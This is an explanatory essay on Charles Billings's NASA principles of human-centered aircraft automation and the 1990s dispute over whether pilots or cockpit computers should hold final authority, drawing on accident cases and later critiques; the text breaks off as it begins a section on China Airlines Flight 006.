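# Human-Centered Aircraft Automation: NASA's 1990s Principles and the Dispute over Pilot Authority

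## Why did NASA start writing principles for cockpit automation?

Human-centered automation means designing the automatic systems of an aircraft or other complex machine around the people who operate it. In aviation, the term is closely tied to Charles Billings, a physician and safety researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) used it to mean automation designed to work cooperatively with human operators in pursuit of stated objectives, and he set out a short chain of principles that begins with the pilot being in command. He was writing about airliners, whose computers could by then do nearly all the continuous work of flying. Aircraft makers had begun to disagree about how much those computers should be able to limit the pilot.

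### How airliners came to fly themselves

An aircraft's wings hold it up by producing lift, which depends on speed and on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical value. Beyond that, the air stops following the wing's upper surface, lift drops and the wing stalls. Stalls usually happen in slow flight, because a slower wing needs a larger angle to carry the same weight, but a wing can stall at any speed.

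Load factor is lift divided by weight, expressed in g. It is 1 g in steady level flight and rises in a turn. In a level turn banked at 60 degrees, the wings carry twice the aircraft's weight, or 2 g. Because lift grows with the square of speed, the stalling speed rises by a factor of the square root of two, an increase of about 41 per cent. Too high a load factor can also break the structure. The flight envelope is the range of speed, load, attitude (pitch and bank) and angle of attack within which the designers mean the aircraft to fly.

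Sir Hiram Maxim patented a device for stabilizing aircraft in 1891, before anyone had flown a powered one. An autopilot senses the aircraft's attitude, originally with gyroscopes, and moves the controls to correct it. The one Wiley Post carried on his solo flight around the world in 1933 held pitch, roll and yaw. Later designs held a heading and an altitude that the pilot had selected. After precise radio beacons arrived in the late 1940s and 1950s, autopilots could also follow a track to an airport and a sloping beam down towards the runway. Billings pictured the pilot's work as a set of nested loops, which autopilots had begun to take over from the inside outward. The innermost loop was second-by-second correction of attitude, the next was the choice of heading, height and speed, and the outermost was the route.

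The flight management system, a computer that stores the route and steers the autopilot along it, extended automation to the outermost loop. Once pilots enter the route on a keypad, the system can guide the aircraft through most of the flight. It came into service alongside the glass cockpit, where electronic screens replace most of the separate dials. In *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, a later NASA review, Rudisill calls the flight management system the major step in the evolution of the flight deck because it combined independent systems into one that could control an entire flight. It also added many more modes, the different ways an automated system can behave, such as holding a speed or a rate of descent, so pilots now had to know which mode was active as well as what the aircraft was doing.

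Until the late 1980s, nearly all airliners had a mechanical or hydraulic path from the pilot's hands to the control surfaces, the hinged parts of the wings and tail that turn the aircraft. Fly-by-wire replaces that path with computers that take the pilot's inputs and move the surfaces. The Airbus A320 brought digital fly-by-wire into airline service in 1988. Billings pointed out that one or more computers stood between the pilot and the machine even with the autopilot off. Designers could use these computers to make an aircraft with little natural stability feel very steady. They could also prevent the pilot from exceeding certain limits of the flight envelope, as Airbus did on the A320.

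Billings sorted this equipment into three categories, two of which he took from Delmar Fadden of Boeing. Control automation guides the aircraft or runs its subsystems, such as fuel, hydraulics and electrical power. Information automation covers the displays, maps, warnings and digital messages that tell pilots about the aircraft and its surroundings. Billings added management automation, in which the pilot sets a goal, such as a route, instead of the heading or altitude given to an autopilot. The flight management system then directs the control automation to fly the route and the information automation to show progress along it. He wanted this third category because pilots' need for information changes so much as they move from the inner loop of direct control to setting goals. A pilot flying by hand sees a mistake almost at once in the way the aircraft moves, but a wrong figure typed into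 a route may have no visible effect until much later.

### From five people to two

Cockpit crews shrank as equipment improved. A long-range airliner of the 1940s could carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios made the radio operator unnecessary, and area navigation systems then replaced the navigator. By the early 1980s, manufacturers were automating the flight engineer's work.

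That last cut was controversial, and a US presidential task force examined it in 1981. The task force thought the new two-pilot aircraft, the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, might be even safer than those then flying. It also said that automation on the Douglas DC-9-80 had changed the number of tasks pilots had but not the nature of those tasks. Billings came to disagree with the second finding. He thought automation had relieved pilots of direct control but increased their mental work, because they now had more systems to program and monitor. Field studies suggested that it reduced workload in cruise, when there was little to do anyway, and could increase it during climb and descent, when pilots were busiest. He left open whether this was inherent in automation or the result of clumsy interfaces.

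*Aviation Safety/Automation Program Conference* (Morello, 1990), the proceedings of a NASA meeting in October 1989, includes slides by Harry Stoll of Boeing that show the scale of the change. Stoll counted 971 lights, gauges and switches on the three-crew 747 and fewer than 400 on the two-crew 747-400. The normal checklists had shrunk from 107 lines to 34. Douglas went further with its MD-11. Billings quoted the company's chief of MD-11 operations on the approach: if the designers knew what they wanted the pilot to do, "don't tell him, do it." The MD-11 therefore rearranges many of its own subsystems after a failure and informs the pilots afterwards.

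### Wiener and Curry's question

Two researchers at Ames had questioned this direction a decade earlier. Renwick Curry worked there, and Earl Wiener was visiting from the University of Miami, where he was an engineering professor. Microprocessors had made it feasible to automate many more cockpit tasks, and in *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) argued that the question was no longer whether a machine could do a task but whether it should. They suspected that cockpit automation might already have gone too far.

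NASA's researchers thought the pressure to automate cockpits was reasonable, but they rejected the belief that automation would remove human error. Crew error figured in many accidents, and some automatic devices had clearly saved lives. After the introduction of the ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain, such crashes fell dramatically. Fuel was also getting expensive. By one analysis they cited, a major US airline that saved 3 per cent of its fuel could raise its profits by 23 per cent.

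Their most telling case was the loss of a Swift Aire Lines Nord 262, a twin-propeller airliner, off Los Angeles in March 1979. The aircraft had a device that detects a loss of engine power just after takeoff and feathers the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air to cut drag. It was meant to keep the crew from shutting down the wrong engine by making the decision for them. A broken hydraulic hose set it off on the right engine, which was running normally. This led the crew to shut down the left engine, the only one still driving the aircraft, and the ditching that followed was fatal.

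In another case, at Denver in 1976, a false stall warning led the crew of a DC-9 to abandon a takeoff at high speed, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Wiener and Curry wondered what would have happened if a computer had made that choice. They observed that the decision to stop or go would then have belonged to "some distant software designer," and left readers to decide whether that was comforting. The same concern runs through much of the later argument over who should have final authority in an emergency.

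The paper also separates automating control from automating monitoring, which designers tended to treat as one thing. Either the pilot or the machine can control the aircraft while the other monitors, and a designer can set the level of automation for each task independently. Heavy automation risks boredom, complacency and fading skill, while too little brings fatigue and overload. Machine monitoring also caused problems because a single fault could set off many alerts at once. A Boeing 707 had 188 warning and caution alerts, and a 747 had 455.

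Wiener and Curry then list fifteen guidelines. One is that systems should be easy to understand, so that operators notice when something is wrong. Another is that an automatic system should do a task the way its users want it done. They noted that some airline pilots would not use the autopilot to track radio beacons, even on coast-to-coast flights, because it rocked the wings and annoyed the passengers. Designers should also keep peaks of workload down, and airlines should train and motivate crews to monitor well and expose them in training to every form of alert.

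This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it was thin. The accidents are illustrations chosen because they fit, and the paper conceded that no investigation had yet named lost flying skill as a contributing factor. It also admitted that many of the guidelines conflict with one another. It gave designers good questions to ask about whether a particular task belonged to the pilot or the computer, but no rule for answering them.

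### A good record and a new kind of accident

By the end of the 1980s, airlines had been flying highly automated two-pilot aircraft for about ten years, and US accident rates had stayed level or fallen. Stoll's slides charted crew-caused accidents up to 1988, and the newest, most automated Boeing types had the lowest rates. Newer aircraft are better in many other ways, so the chart cannot show how much of the improvement came from automation, but it did not suggest that glass cockpits were dangerous. In August 1988, a workshop of industry, NASA and regulators had concluded that automation was a clear benefit. One airline told the workshop that it had flown the 767 since 1982 without a damaging accident or incident.

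Billings accepted all this, but explained that people were still worried because the overall rate hid two opposite trends. Crashes into terrain had dropped sharply after the ground proximity warning system was introduced, but several accidents, and a larger number of incidents, had arisen from the interaction between pilots and automation.

The cases he listed involved different problems. The crews of a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas took off without checking that the aircraft was properly configured, and the automatic warning that should have caught the omission failed. The automation on an Indian Airlines A320 at Bangalore and an Aeromexico DC-10 leaving Frankfurt worked as designed, but in a mode unsafe for the circumstances. The crew of a China Airlines 747 near San Francisco did not realise that the autopilot was close to the limit of what it could do. Incident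 reports also described pilots gradually coming to treat backup devices, such as altitude alerts, as their main reminder because the devices nearly always worked.

Billings called these events "a new class of potentially preventable mishaps." The claim is statistically weak because he gave no count of how often automation had prevented other kinds of accidents. He also acknowledged that the available information seldom separated a bad idea for automation from a good idea badly carried out. His case for acting held even if the accident rate stayed steady, because forecasters expected US passenger numbers to grow by 75 per cent by the end of the century, and more traffic at the same rate would mean more crashes.

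Manufacturers saw some of the same difficulties. Stoll listed savings and fewer errors among automation's effects, but also boredom, poorer understanding of the aircraft, and overuse that left crews less able to fall back on their own skills. He added that pilots did not always learn what the designer had intended.

The airlines put the complaint most sharply. In April 1989 the Air Transport Association, which represented the US carriers, published a national plan for improving safety through human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Automation was first on its list. According to the plan, the industry had believed in the 1970s and early 1980s that it should automate as much as possible, but incidents and accidents had since cast doubt on that assumption. The association's fundamental concern was "the lack of a scientifically based philosophy of automation" for deciding which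 tasks to give the machine and which to give the pilot. It assumed that people would still manage the aviation system through 2010, and it wanted automation that would assist them.

### Billings and his three documents

Billings came to the problem through medicine. According to the obituary printed with the Aerospace Medical Association's *Ethics in the Workplace* (2010), he served with a fighter wing in England as a US Air Force flight surgeon, a doctor who looks after aircrew. He then spent about two decades in aviation medicine at Ohio State University. At NASA he helped create the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and controllers report mistakes and near misses without risking their careers. By 2010 it had received more than 780,000 reports. He retired as chief scientist at Ames and returned to Ohio State, according to Wesleyan University's *Charles E. Billings ’50*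 (2013).

The reporting system partly shaped Billings's writing on automation. It gave him years of accounts from crews who had misunderstood their equipment and recovered, while accident investigators see only the failures that end badly.

Work that led to the principles began in 1987 with the planning of a NASA research programme on aviation safety and automation. At the October 1989 meeting, Billings and his Ames colleague Curtis Graeber presented an early version consisting of a premise, an axiom and corollaries. They asked whether "human-centered automation" was more than a catchy phrase, and invited criticism from the specialists in the room. They had already applied the scheme to a few accidents and existing systems, and reported that it identified shortcomings, especially in the handling of information, though this was a modest test because those shortcomings were already known.

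The full memorandum came out in August 1991 as an unedited quick release. Billings said the airline association's plan was a large part of the motivation for it. He wrote it for cockpit designers, airlines and pilots, but warned that it was not a handbook for designers. He thought automation was as much an art as a science and that many of his points were open to argument.

Billings thanked nineteen people for reviewing drafts of the memorandum. Two were from Boeing, one from Douglas and two from the Air Line Pilots Association, the US pilots' union; others worked for NASA, the aviation regulator, the accident investigation board and universities. None were from Airbus, although the memorandum repeatedly discusses the A320, the company's newest design and the one that raised the hardest questions for his principles. Billings said that he meant no criticism of aircraft then in service.

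*Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996) extended the argument to air traffic control and traced the problems to four properties of automated systems: complexity, autonomy, coupling (the way one part's behaviour affects another's) and opacity, or inadequate feedback to the people in charge. *Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1997) expanded and revised the technical papers into a book. Sidney Dekker, later a professor of human factors and safety, worked on the book as Billings's research assistant at Ohio State. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls that Billings "laid down the law": people who remain responsible for safety must keep the authority to exercise that responsibility.

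## What do the principles say, and does each follow from the last?

Billings's 1991 scheme has a premise and seven principles. The premise is that a human operator bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of a flight. Billings concluded that the pilot must be in command. To command effectively, the pilot must be involved in the operation, and to be involved, the pilot must be informed. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automated systems, which must therefore be predictable. The last two principles, which get less attention, are that automated systems must also be able to monitor the pilot and that each person or machine in the system must know what the others intend.

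Billings called the pilot's command axiomatic in civil aviation and the other principles corollaries, but the steps in his argument have different kinds of support. The step to command relies on law, others depend on facts about people and computers, and the step from involvement to information is almost true by definition.

### Why keep a pilot at all?

The legal premise is section 91.3 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 91.3), which makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" and "the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as necessary, but must explain the deviation in writing if the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), asks. Billings took the regulations to give pilots "essentially unlimited authority" so that they could meet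 their responsibility.

Section 91.3 does not reduce the pilot's responsibility as automation increases. In a talk covered in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, the aviation researcher Amy Pritchett made this point, saying that the pilot in command, even one flying remotely from the ground, is responsible for the outcome no matter how much of the flying a computer does.

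Billings also had an empirical premise, which he reached by asking why airliners needed pilots when computers could already do most of the flying. He asked whether automating the rest might be easier, and even cheaper, than accommodating a person.

He answered that designers cannot foresee everything that will happen to an aircraft. Weather is only partly predictable. Aircraft also break in ways nobody planned for. He cited a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989, whose crew steered with engine thrust after an engine broke apart and disabled the flight controls. He also cited a United 747 that lost a cargo door and an Aloha Airlines 737 that lost part of its fuselage near Hawaii. Automation can fail unpredictably too, and a small anomaly can spread, as he thought an air traffic control breakdown around Atlanta in 1980 had shown. He argued that people are good at picking a signal out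 of noise, reasoning under uncertainty and forming abstract concepts, so they can deal with failures that no designer imagined, while computers could do so only in narrow, well-understood domains.

These cases are good evidence that surprises happen and that crews sometimes save an aircraft from them. They are weaker evidence for the pilot's authority over a computer, because in all three aircraft metal failed and the crew had no working automation to overrule. They are also cases in which people did well, and Billings knew that the comparison with computers did not always favour people, since he opened the same memorandum by calling human error the dominant cause of aircraft accidents. His judgement of what computers could not do was based on the computers of 1991, so it is the part of the argument that technical progress is most likely to undermine.

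The two premises support different conclusions. The law establishes who is responsible for a flight, but it is not evidence that this arrangement makes flights safer. Billings's claim about surprises gives a reason to keep a person aboard with broad authority, because nobody can list in advance the situations that will require it. Either premise could change without the other. For example, Congress could rewrite the law even if computers got no better at handling the unexpected.

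### Does responsibility entail authority?

Billings based the command principle on the fallibility of automation, and noted that digital devices in particular fail at unpredictable times with unpredictable symptoms. In his view, the pilot's responsibilities include noticing the failure, correcting its effects and carrying on safely until the automation recovers, so designers must not build automation that can stop the pilot from doing this. He concluded that automation must not put an aircraft into a state that people could not manage if the automation failed. Read literally, this rule excludes any airliner that only its computers can keep stable.

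The MITRE Corporation, an engineering firm that advised the FAA, had described a future air traffic system in which computers would do much of the controller's work. Pilots would still be responsible for their aircraft, and controllers for keeping aircraft apart. Billings did not expect an argument over those responsibilities. He thought the open issue was whether pilots and controllers would have enough authority to carry them out.

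Section 91.3 gives the pilot responsibility and authority in the same sentence, so in law the authority does not have to be derived from the responsibility. But legal authority is a right to decide, which a pilot can assert against a controller, an airline or a rule. It does not guarantee that the aircraft will do whatever the pilot asks. An engine can produce only so much thrust, and nobody thinks this infringes the captain's authority. Billings needed a further premise to get from the pilot's final say to a ban on computers that refuse the pilot's commands. That premise was that a refusal could leave pilots unable to do what they are responsible for.

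Sometimes that premise is plainly true. Billings's example was an electronic engine controller that protected an engine by cutting its power to idle when it detected that the engine was turning too fast. Some of these devices did this even if the aircraft's other engines weren't running, and the crew had no way to lock the function out, so a pilot could lose power from the only working engine. Billings called this "potentially insubordinate" automation.

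There is also a moral argument that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they cannot control. This is persuasive, but it shows only that responsibility and authority should match. Giving the pilot more authority would fix a mismatch, but so would giving the pilot less responsibility, for instance by making manufacturers answer for what their software does. Billings ruled out the second option by assuming that human operators would remain responsible.

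Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had reviewed a draft of the 1991 memorandum, later treated the allocation of responsibility as unsettled. Sheridan (2014) observed in *Automation as alien* that when hardware fails, people can usually detect the fault and blame the automation or whoever designed, installed or maintained it. More often the situation is unclear because the weather was unusual, the software was not written for quite what happened, or the crew slightly misunderstood what the automation was doing. Sheridan wanted developers to have a policy with clear guidelines for allocating authority and responsibility. On that view, the distribution of responsibility is one of the things designers have to decide, so it cannot be a fixed starting point for design.

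A more direct challenge came from *Automation* (1997), a chapter of a National Research Council report on air traffic control. The council, a US scientific advisory body, granted that many people feel more comfortable if a human is ultimately in charge, but questioned whether the comfort was justified: "Humans are not known for their reliability; machines are." A person can always turn the automation off, but this may take longer than the process allows. The nuclear industry had concluded that operators were too slow and undependable under stress to handle certain steps after a loss of reactor coolant. Its standard practice came to require that any safety action needed within ten minutes of a major event be automatic, with the operator watching but not intervening. The council thought that whether a human or a machine should have final authority probably depends on the context.

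Billings left some room for this. One of his guidelines is that designers should not remove the pilot's power to exceed normal operating limits "without truly compelling reasons for doing so," which implies that such reasons could exist. Elsewhere he wrote that designers would have to show conclusively that their automation had no inadequacies before the industry could consider bypassing the human operator. The command principle makes most sense as a presumption in the pilot's favor. It is reasonable to ask those who would overrule the pilot to show that the automation will perform better. But no engineered system can be conclusively proven to have no inadequacies, so in practice his presumption comes close to an absolute rule.

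### What does command require?

Each principle after the command principle describes something the pilot needs to satisfy the one before it. Failing to meet any of these requirements therefore weakens command, but meeting them all does not guarantee it. A well-informed, fully involved pilot can still make the wrong decision, or find that the aircraft has no control that would help.

Billings used "involvement" to mean that pilots should have an active role, either controlling the aircraft directly or managing the people and machines to which they had delegated control. Pilots could therefore be involved without flying by hand. He wanted designers to give pilots meaningful and relevant tasks throughout a flight so that they did not become too remote from its details. He thought such remoteness had contributed to some of the accidents he studied, including the China Airlines 747 upset near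 San Francisco.

Command does not legally require constant involvement. On a long flight with extra pilots aboard, the captain sleeps for part of the night and is still the pilot in command. In practice, though, a commander needs to be able to step in before a problem becomes unrecoverable. Whether that is possible depends on how long the problem takes to develop and how long the person takes to understand it and act. Half an hour is enough for a pilot who has been reading a newspaper to deal with a fault, but even an attentive pilot may be too late if it leaves only ten seconds.

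Sheridan's later writing fits this reading. He argued that being "in the loop", meaning taking part in sensing, deciding and acting, is a matter of degree, because automation comes in levels. He also warned that switching off the automation and taking over by hand can take much longer than designers expect. Shneiderman (2020) treated human control and the level of automation as independent dimensions, and set the goal of having a high level of both. If that is possible, people can command a process without doing much of it themselves.

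Billings's best reply is that nobody knows which ten seconds of a ten-hour flight will matter, so it is far easier to have the pilot there when needed "if he or she is there all the time." This practical argument is fairly good for flying near the ground, where there is little time, but weaker in cruise, where many faults leave time to brief the pilot.

The step from involvement to information is the safest in the scheme. Billings wrote that without information about the operation, involvement becomes unpredictable and decisions approach randomness, and it is hard to imagine a counterexample. But the principle leaves the designer to decide how much information the pilot needs in normal flight and in an emergency. Billings thought that too much information could be at least as dangerous as too little, and asked for at least a guaranteed minimum, presented so that the pilot would very probably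 take it in. The National Research Council pointed out that applying the principle literally would produce an information explosion and more work.

The monitoring principle follows from the need for information because the automation is one of the things a pilot needs to be informed about. Billings compared automation to another crew member, whom pilots have to watch for lapses or incapacity. In most aircraft systems of the time, the pilot learned of a fault only when duplicate computers disagreed or when a failure was bad enough to disrupt the function. The pilot then usually had to take over at once, and Billings argued that nobody can do this without already knowing what the automation has been doing. The principle therefore also depends on the empirical premise that machines can fail. If automation never failed, a pilot might still want to follow its work, but the case for requiring it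 would be much weaker.

The "therefore" in the demand for predictability is justified, because to notice that a system is misbehaving, the pilot has to compare its behaviour with an internal model of what it normally does. Billings wanted pilots to know the full range of behaviour that the designers allowed, as well as the usual behaviour, and to treat anything they had not predicted as a fault. The demand applies to normal operation, so it is consistent with his preceding point that the machines fail unpredictably. It matters because of that point, since pilots can recognise an unpredictable failure only if the system's normal behaviour is regular.

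Billings may have asked for slightly more than the argument supports. A captain cannot predict everything a first officer will do, and monitors the first officer largely by checking whether the aircraft is where they agreed it should be. A pilot could also monitor a machine by its results, if the pilot knew its goal and had time to correct it. Billings included the ability to observe results in his account of predictability, and he listed knowledge of the machine's goal as a separate principle.

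### Automation that monitors the pilot

The requirement that automated systems monitor the pilot rests on human fallibility and does not follow from the pilot's command. Billings wrote that people fail too, and that their failures may also be unpredictable, so people and automation should check each other. Incident reports confirmed that warning devices had prevented accidents, but the takeoffs at Detroit and Dallas had shown the danger of a device that fails without alerting the crew. A second device could check the first, but it might need a third to check it, and so on indefinitely.

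He thought one promising use was to catch the errors pilots make when typing navigation data into the flight management system, since some of these had serious effects long afterwards. Decisions are much harder to monitor, because a computer cannot tell whether a pilot who does nothing has chosen not to act or has failed to act. On a very long cruise, hours pass without any need for a decision, so the computer has little evidence of whether the crew is alert.

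Billings based the pilot's authority partly on the fact that machines fail unpredictably, but he acknowledged that people do too, so fallibility alone cannot explain why the pilot should have the last word. For that, he relied on the law and on his belief that people are more versatile than any machine. He also concluded that the people in the system have final responsibility for monitoring one another. The 1991 principle does not settle whether a machine that detects a pilot's error may do more than raise an alarm.

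Shared knowledge of intent makes the monitoring useful, because a monitor who does not know what someone is trying to do cannot tell a mistake from a change of plan. In ordinary flight, pilots declare their intent to controllers by filing a flight plan and to the flight management system by entering a route, and controllers declare theirs by issuing a clearance. This exchange tends to break down in emergencies. Billings cited a study in which handling an in-flight emergency led to another problem in about a third of cases, usually one involving a different aircraft. He admitted that the data could not prove that better communication would have prevented these later problems, though he thought it likely for some.

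He also noticed that MITRE's plans had aircraft send their intentions to the controllers' computers, so that the computers could predict conflicts, but did not provide for the computers' intentions to go back to the aircraft. The National Research Council later stressed that the controller must also know the pilot's intentions. Sending a route straight to an aircraft's flight management system tells the pilot what the controller wants, but that alone does not satisfy the principle.

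### The boundary of the concept

Billings defined human-centered automation broadly, requiring only that it cooperate with people towards stated objectives. The definition covers remotely controlled aircraft, since a pilot still manages them. It also covers intelligent tools that can learn a task and then carry it out independently, as long as a person remains responsible for directing them. He excluded fully manual systems, because they contain no automation, and fully autonomous, robotic systems, which are not human-centered "by definition" because nobody has a critical role in them once they have been built.

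This exclusion is only a matter of vocabulary. A pilotless, unsupervised airliner would fall outside the concept, but that is no reason not to build one. Anyone who objected to building it would have to return to the empirical premise and argue that such an aircraft could not cope with the unexpected.

The definition is less helpful for most real systems, which lie between the extremes. The National Research Council compared Billings's principles with Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 9 it acts and then decides whether to report what it did, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The council judged that the principles would seem to rule out levels 9 and 10 for complex decisions. The principles do not clearly settle level 7, at which the computer acts and then always reports what it did. The MD-11 rearranged its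 subsystems after a failure in roughly this way, and Billings left open whether that was a good idea until airlines had more experience with it.

The classification also depends on whether one considers individual tasks or the whole system. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) sorts automation by task and says that any discussion of automation must specify which tasks are automated and to what extent. Billings applied his definition to the whole system. An autopilot holding an altitude makes every small correction by itself, but the flight as a whole is human-centered because a pilot chose the altitude and can change it. His definition does not specify how many tasks a designer can automate in this way before the pilot's role stops being critical.

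### How the wording changed

Billings kept the same order of ideas through the 1990s but applied them more and more widely. In 1991 he wrote about aircraft and often mentioned controllers only in brackets, as when he said that automation exists to assist "pilots (and controllers)". He replaced "Aircraft" with "Aviation" in the title of the 1996 memorandum.

The list had grown by the time of the 1997 book. Inagaki (2006), in *Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation*, lists nine principles, citing the book and a 1998 publication of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The two additions are that designers need a good reason for automating any function, and that automation must be simple to learn and operate. Billings had already included both in 1991, among the general guidelines that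 followed his seven principles, but he wrote "should" where the later list has "must".

In February 1997 Billings, by then retired from NASA, offered his principles for human-machine systems in general, in a plenary talk at the National Science Foundation workshop "Issues Concerning Human-Centered Intelligent Systems". Much of the audience worked in computing, and he told them he was there as a user of the technology. Notes from one discussion group, by Lesk, Wiederhold and colleagues, in *Serving Human Needs Through Human Centered Systems*, list him alongside Shneiderman.

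| | 1991 memorandum | Inagaki's list, after the 1997 book | 1997 talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Ultimate, for the safety of flight operations | Ultimate, for the safety of the aviation system | Entire, for the outcomes of human-machine processes |
| Command | The human operator must be in command | The human must be in command | Full authority over the systems, with the means to intervene constructively |
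| Involvement | An active role, either controlling or managing | Needed for effective command | Continuing and active, so that the person can step back in after a failure |
| Reasons for automating | A separate guideline | One of the principles | Not among the principles |
| Intent | Each element must know the others' | Each element must know the others' | Each intelligent agent must know the other agents' |

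Two of these changes affect the argument. First, Billings explained command in the talk as having the means to intervene. This is clearer than the dictionary definition he had used in 1991, "authority to command", and shows that a legal right is not enough. He also warned that a programmer could take authority over the aircraft away from the pilot with a line or two of code. Second, he justified involvement by the need to step back in when the machine fails, whereas in 1991 he had stressed the need to remain in command. This makes involvement easier to test, because an experimenter can measure how well people recover from a failure.

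The shift from "ultimate" to "entire" responsibility is harder to defend. A person can be ultimately responsible for an outcome while a designer or maintenance engineer shares the blame, but if that person is entirely responsible, no one else shares it. This is a strange position for someone whose main complaint was about design.

The wider scope also weakens the command principle. Billings was convinced that his principles applied in many domains, but the command principle assumes a trained operator who has time to act. Inagaki compared pilots with car drivers. An airliner's collision avoidance system issues an instruction to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and the crew should respond within five seconds. A car's collision warning comes at most a few seconds before impact. In an analysis of 359 head-on and rear-end collisions in Japan, 37.9 per cent of drivers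 had neither steered nor braked. A car that brakes by itself when the driver fails to respond violates the command principle, but Inagaki did not think this was enough reason to forbid it. He concluded that each form of transport needs its own version of human-centered automation.

### Sheridan's objection

By the mid-1990s the phrase "human-centered automation" was popular enough to worry people who sympathised with the idea. Sheridan asked in the subtitle of *Human centered automation* (1995) whether it was an oxymoron or common sense. He complained that the idea was fashionable but that few people agreed on its precise meaning. According to Inagaki, Sheridan had distinguished ten meanings by 2002 and found contradictions among them.

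The National Research Council's chapter of 1997 introduces the subject in nearly the same words as Sheridan's abstract and gives eighteen meanings. Seven are Billings's own principles, and two more concern ease of training and similarity between related models of a machine. Taking those away, but keeping final authority, which the council treated as the same thing as command, leaves ten, which are almost certainly Sheridan's:

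- Give people and machines the tasks that each does best.
- Keep the operator in the decision and control loop.
- Keep the operator as the final authority.
- Make the job easier, more enjoyable or more satisfying.
- Empower the operator as much as possible.
- Generate trust in the automation.
- Offer computer advice on everything the operator might want to know.
- Reduce human error and variability.
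- Make the operator a supervisor of automatic systems.
- Achieve the best combination of human and automatic control, judged by explicit objectives.

Each of these sounds harmless, but several conflict. Supervisors step out of the inner control loop, sometimes for long periods, and may know as little about the details as a manager with many layers of staff below. The easiest job is one with nothing to do, which makes people drowsy. A designer who removes all variability from the operator's behaviour also removes the freedom to improvise. On several Apollo missions, for example, ground controllers had to "fool the computer" with non-standard instructions to get around faults. If the best combination of human and machine changes from moment to moment, people may not know who is in charge.

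Other writers gave the phrase further meanings. Mitchell's *Human-Centered Automation* (1996) used it for an engineering method built around a model of how operators interact with a complex system. The model helps divide control between people and computers and run displays, assistants and tutoring programs. Billings knew that the label was easy to claim. In his 1997 talk, he repeated a warning from David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State, that "the road to technology-centered systems is paved with human-centered intentions."

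Billings's wording gives "human-centered" a reasonably definite meaning, which answers much of the charge of vagueness. He wanted pilots to be able to find out when their trust in automation was misplaced, and did not ask designers to maximise that trust. He argued against giving pilots all the information available, and he did not promise them an enjoyable job or advice on everything. He dealt with the conflict between supervising and staying in the loop by counting managing automation as an active role.

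That answer leaves conflicts unresolved. A pilot needs enough information to stay involved but not so much that the important part gets lost, and Billings gave no measure for finding the right amount. The National Research Council also complained that designers could not always tell whether a particular subsystem met a principle, or how to change it if it did not. The principles are more useful for raising questions about a design than for determining whether it complies.

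In *Human-Automation Coordination Mediated by Reciprocal Sociality*, Sawaragi (2002) went further and called human-centered design a mirage. He wanted people and machines to negotiate as equal partners, with the computer contributing knowledge of what is physically feasible and the person contributing preferences. He also thought that knowledge of each other's intent has to develop continuously as the two work together, which usefully corrects the idea that a display can supply it once. But his complaint that human-centered design treats the user as a passive processor of information hardly fits Billings, who put active involvement second on his list. Equal partners also need a way to settle disagreements when there is no time to negotiate, and Billings's command principle provides one.

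Sheridan's most serious objection was that engineers kept a human in the system to monitor the automation, supervise it and step in when it failed, although it had become evident that people may not perform well in that role. More precise wording of the principles cannot fix this. The principle that the pilot must be able to monitor the automation places a requirement on the machine, and a manufacturer can satisfy it with clear displays and sensible alarms even if the pilot isn't paying attention. Billings's remedy was to give pilots real work to do throughout the flight.

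## How can a pilot stay involved when the aircraft flies itself?

Billings arranged the ways of controlling an aircraft on a scale from direct manual control to autonomous operation. The pilot becomes less involved as the automation takes over more of the flying.

| Step | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct manual control | The pilot moves the controls and works from the basic instruments | Hand flying without computed guidance |
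| Assisted manual control | The pilot flies with computed help | A flight director, a display that shows which way to steer |
| Shared control | Computers reshape the pilot's inputs before moving the control surfaces | Hand flying in an A320 |
| Management by delegation | The pilot sets targets and the automation flies to them | An autopilot holding a selected heading and altitude |
| Management by consent | The automation proposes a step and acts only once the pilot agrees | An A320 waiting for the pilot before it starts down |
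| Management by exception | The automation acts unless the pilot objects | A flight management system following a stored route |
| Autonomous operation | The automation follows its designers' instructions and needs no attention from the pilot | An MD-11 rearranging its subsystems after a failure |

A pilot can be at several points on the scale at once, such as when setting the thrust by hand while the autopilot steers. No airliner of 1991 could operate entirely at either end. Even when the pilot flies by hand, a yaw damper usually stops the nose from swinging side to side. Billings wanted designers to offer a reasonable range of levels of automation because pilots differ in skill, tiredness and recent practice, but he acknowledged that every extra option adds expense and training time.

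Management by consent and management by exception differ in what happens when the pilot does nothing. If the crew has programmed a descent to begin at a certain point, an aircraft under management by exception starts down when it gets there. The A320 stays at its cruising altitude until a pilot releases it, which was the first case of management by consent that Billings knew of in aircraft automation. Although he noted that one could even say a yaw damper works by consent, since pilots of older aircraft can switch it off, that stretches the term too far, because being able to stop a machine that is already acting defines management by exception.

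Autonomous devices can add to a pilot's work when the pilot wants to do something unusual. Piper, a maker of light aircraft, fitted its Arrow models with a device that lowered the landing gear whenever airspeed and power fell, to prevent landings with the wheels up. The device worked well, but a pilot who wanted to fly slowly at altitude had to keep pressing a bypass switch to hold the wheels up, often when flying the aircraft required both hands.

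### China Airlines Flight 006

The China Airlines 747 upset that Billings cited happened in February 1985. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs it almost second by second from the flight recorder.

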